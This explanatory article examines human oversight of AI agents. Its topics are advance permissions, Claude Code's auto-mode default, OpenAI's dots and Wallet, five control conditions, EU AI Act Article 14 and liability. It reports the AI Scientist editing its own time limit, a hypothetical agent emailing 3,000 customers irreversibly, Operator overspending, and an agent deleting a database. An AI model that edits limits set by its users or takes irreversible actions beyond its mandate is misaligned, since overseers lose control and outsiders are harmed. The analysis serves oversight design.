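Suppose the agent had also discovered that 3,000 customers already had receipts with the wrong date, and that it could email them corrections through the company's system. The emails would go to people outside the company and nobody could take them back, though the request to fix the receipt date might seem to cover sending them. The developer didn't foresee the library either, but a library is an ordinary part of such a repair and easy to remove.

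Trębacz and colleagues hope companies will eventually be able to trust agents with the same permissions as employees, though they say this isn't possible yet. Employees also make many decisions without asking, but an employee would usually know that the company wouldn't want a mass email sent without warning, and would have to answer for sending one.

General permission can also let an agent change limits the user set. Passi and Singh describe the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Permission to edit the code technically covered that edit, so important limits need to be kept where the agent can't change them.

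For payments, an August article in Fortune (2026) proposes a more precise form of advance permission:

1. The company that provides the agent keeps a digitally signed record of the rule the user approved, tied to one task.
2. At checkout, the retailer compares the purchase with that rule. If the user has prohibited buying, the sale stops, even if the agent has wider access to the account.
3. A bank transfer or the release of medical records can trigger a new request for confirmation.
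4. If the agent passes work to another agent, the original limits still apply.

This would stop purchases the user had ruled out, but not unwanted purchases that satisfy the rule. AARP, an American organization for older people, recalls that OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs. A rule allowing up to $50 for groceries would have permitted that purchase.

In Claude Code's auto mode, users cannot give advance permission for some actions. According to Anthropic, the automated reviewer should never approve sending the user's code or secrets to an external destination. Users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organizations can restrict other actions in the same way.

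A user's general permission is most convincing as approval for steps that are normal for the task and easy to undo. If a step affects other people or can't be undone, the agent should ask first unless the user has specifically permitted that kind of action.

### The change of default

Anthropic announced on August 7, 2026 that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. The effect of the change depended on the user's existing settings.

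| User's situation | Change |
|---|---|
| Had never chosen a mode | A notice in the product, then new sessions in auto mode |
| Had chosen a different default | Possibly a one-time offer to switch |
| Team administrator had set a default | None |
| Used an Enterprise plan or one of the cloud platforms | Auto mode stayed optional, but Anthropic planned to make it the default later |

People who had chosen a setting kept it unless they agreed to change it. But some people who had never touched the setting may have been happy with manual approval and had no reason to select it, since it was already the default. The software could not distinguish them from people who had never thought about the setting.

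Nor can we tell what users want from how many use auto mode now. Let k be the share of people who keep whatever default they get, and a the share of the others who choose auto mode. Then

share using auto mode when manual is the default = (1 − k) × a
share using auto mode when auto is the default = k + (1 − k) × a

Suppose 60% of users keep whatever default they are given, and half of the rest choose auto mode. Making auto mode the default then raises its use from 20% to 80% without changing anybody's preferences. Under the old default, many people likewise had approval prompts without having asked for them.

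Neither default shows real consent, so it is better to judge them by how well they protect people who never choose. The experiment with planted commands favours auto mode for typical users, though not necessarily for careful ones. A default can also be easier to accept if people know about it and can change it easily. In Claude Code, users can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut or a menu. Administrators can set the default for an organization or turn auto mode off.

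An employer may choose which mode its employees use. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Gusto adopted it because frequent prompts were leading engineers to bypass the checks entirely, and the reviewer has since blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. Passi and Singh argue that an organization should make people responsible for oversight only if they have the time, training, authority and expertise to do it. An employee who has to answer for an agent's work but can't choose how closely to supervise it may lack that authority.

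On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organizations. The safety results Anthropic published with the August announcement cover only Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence for apps where people do other kinds of work.

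### Email, purchases and accounts

Anthropic notes in its study of usage logs that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare it before release. An email to a customer has no tests to pass, and the customer may act on it before anyone notices a mistake.

OpenAI's dots are personal agents in ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. The company introduced them on September 29, 2026, and extended them to its cheaper Plus plan on December 2. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that users choose what a dot can do alone and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists custom rules and a separate check before dots act.

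How much approval a dot needs depends on what it is doing. When nobody is using it, a dot looks for ways to help by reading connected apps with read-only tools (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). One early tester's dot found a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it after the tester approved. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that finds a lower price on a recently bought television and starts a refund request once the user approves.

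When a ChatGPT dot signs in to a website, the user approves the login once and the dot stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). That one approval may allow many different actions on the account. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* points out that finding a better internet deal is a much smaller step than signing the user up with a new provider.

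Purchases get the strictest check. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the payment feature that OpenAI launched for some American users in November. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The approval creates a record, and the agent never gets the real card number.

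Asking for a fingerprint to approve a purchase is close to the deliberate friction that Passi and Singh recommend, because the request comes just before the money moves and includes the facts the user needs. But a fingerprint shows who approved a purchase, not whether they read the total. If people start approving dozens of purchases a week, they may give each one as little attention as developers give routine commands. OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents make purchases without asking, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Users would then rely on permission given in advance, which has the difficulty shown in the eggs example.

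Dots also became available by default to eligible Enterprise workspaces on November 18, unless an administrator opted out. This lets employees create a dot, which is a smaller step than letting one act without approval.

A personal agent needs more than its user's permission, because other companies can refuse to deal with agents at all. Constantin reports that United Airlines plans to block them from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform.

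### Five conditions for control

Both sides of the dispute could accept a person looking away under the right conditions. The table compares five of them.

| Condition | What it protects | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded access | Anything outside the boundary, even when nobody is watching | The agent can reach more than the user realizes, or does damage inside the boundary |
| Readable records | The ability to find out what happened and who allowed it | Nobody reads them, or the harm is already done |
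| Reversibility | Files and data that someone can restore | Leaked secrets, sent emails, or a backup that the agent deletes too |
| A working stop | Whatever the agent hasn't yet reached | The harm is too fast, or the user doesn't notice it |
| Questions at important points | Decisions that depend on what only the user knows | The agent doesn't ask, or the user answers without reading |

These conditions would have different effects in the case of the 3,000 emails. If the agent can draft emails but not send them, no customer gets one by mistake. If the agent asks the developer before sending the first email, that would also prevent the problem, provided the developer reads the question. If the agent sends 50 emails a minute and the developer stops it after ten minutes, 500 customers will have received one. Good records would identify those customers, so the company could send them an apology.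 Reversibility wouldn't help, because the company can't retrieve the emails.

Only the limit on access would have protected every customer without anyone paying attention at the time. But it would also have blocked correct emails that the company wanted to send. A company that relies on boundaries alone must either restrict useful work or allow some harmful actions, so it is still useful for the agent to ask questions at a few points.

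Records need to show why something happened as well as what happened. OpenAI notes that an ordinary security log can show that a file changed without showing why. Codex can also log the user's request, approval decisions and the results of the agent's actions. At OpenAI, an AI agent analyses these logs when a security alert arrives, and the security team reviews its analysis. This saves people from reading long logs, but they may miss anything the analysis leaves out. Passi and Singh recommend making it easier to connect a finished result to the steps that produced it.

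Stopping an agent becomes harder when several organizations are involved. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, argue that a company's controls reach only the agents it governs. If the company's agent sends a wrong order to a supplier and the supplier's agent starts processing it, pausing the company's agent won't stop the supplier. Reid and colleagues also warn that oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene.

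### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee these systems effectively while the systems are in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider (usually the company that develops the system) builds in some of the oversight measures and can leave others to the deployer, the organization that uses the system.

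As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

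Article 14 generally doesn't require a person to approve each action, so it is mostly compatible with Anthropic's view of control. But it does require knowledge and monitoring, which Passi and Singh emphasize, and it requires prior approval in one especially sensitive case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must normally confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

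An agent needs to be in a safe state when it stops. If someone stops an agent halfway through moving customer records, some records may be in the old database and others in the new one. A stop button that just ends the program could leave the company with a worse problem than letting the agent finish.

The rule on automation bias requires that people be able to stay aware of the bias, which is easier than preventing it. In the survey of agent users, those who knew of incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when a person has recognized automation bias. A company could teach its reviewers about the bias without knowing whether they then catch more errors.

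Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that came into force on July 27 postponed them (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists December 2, 2027 as the start date for the uses in Annex III of the Act, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Annex III covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

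An ordinary coding agent that fixes receipts probably falls outside both groups. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and general software development isn't among those fields. If a company uses the agent to write a program that ranks job applicants, the program is likely to be high-risk, but this doesn't automatically make the agent high-risk.

The boundary is less clear for general-purpose agents. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, which aren't legally binding, a general-purpose system can count as high-risk if its provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses in its instructions and marketing (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*). A provider that advertises an agent for any office task might therefore need to rule out ranking job applicants. The draft also treats several AI systems that contribute to one decision as a single system (WSGR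 Data Advisor, 2026). According to Arthur Cox, a company can't avoid the high-risk category by involving a person in the decision, because this doesn't change what the system is for.

### Who pays for a mistake

Article 14 sets requirements for design and oversight but doesn't specify who must compensate a company whose database an agent deletes. That depends on the contracts between the companies and the applicable liability law.

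The rules are clearer for card purchases. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Visa would handle disputes over agents' purchases essentially as it handles any others, by asking whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. People who pay through ChatGPT Wallet also keep their card's protections for eligible disputes, such as those over defective items.

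Requiring approval for each purchase makes the user's intention easier to prove, but it could also hurt a user who approved the wrong item without reading the screen. With only a general spending limit, the user's intention is less clear. Someone who allows $50 for groceries intends to buy groceries, but may not have intended to buy $31 eggs. Visa's first question doesn't specify whether the permission or the particular purchase should count.

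Coding agents have no equivalent of a card dispute. Several parties may also have contributed to the damage, as the agent, PocketOS and Railway all did in the April deletion. Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents and those that deploy them to share responsibility for oversight, so it doesn't all fall on the user. Article 14 divides oversight similarly, but only for high-risk systems.
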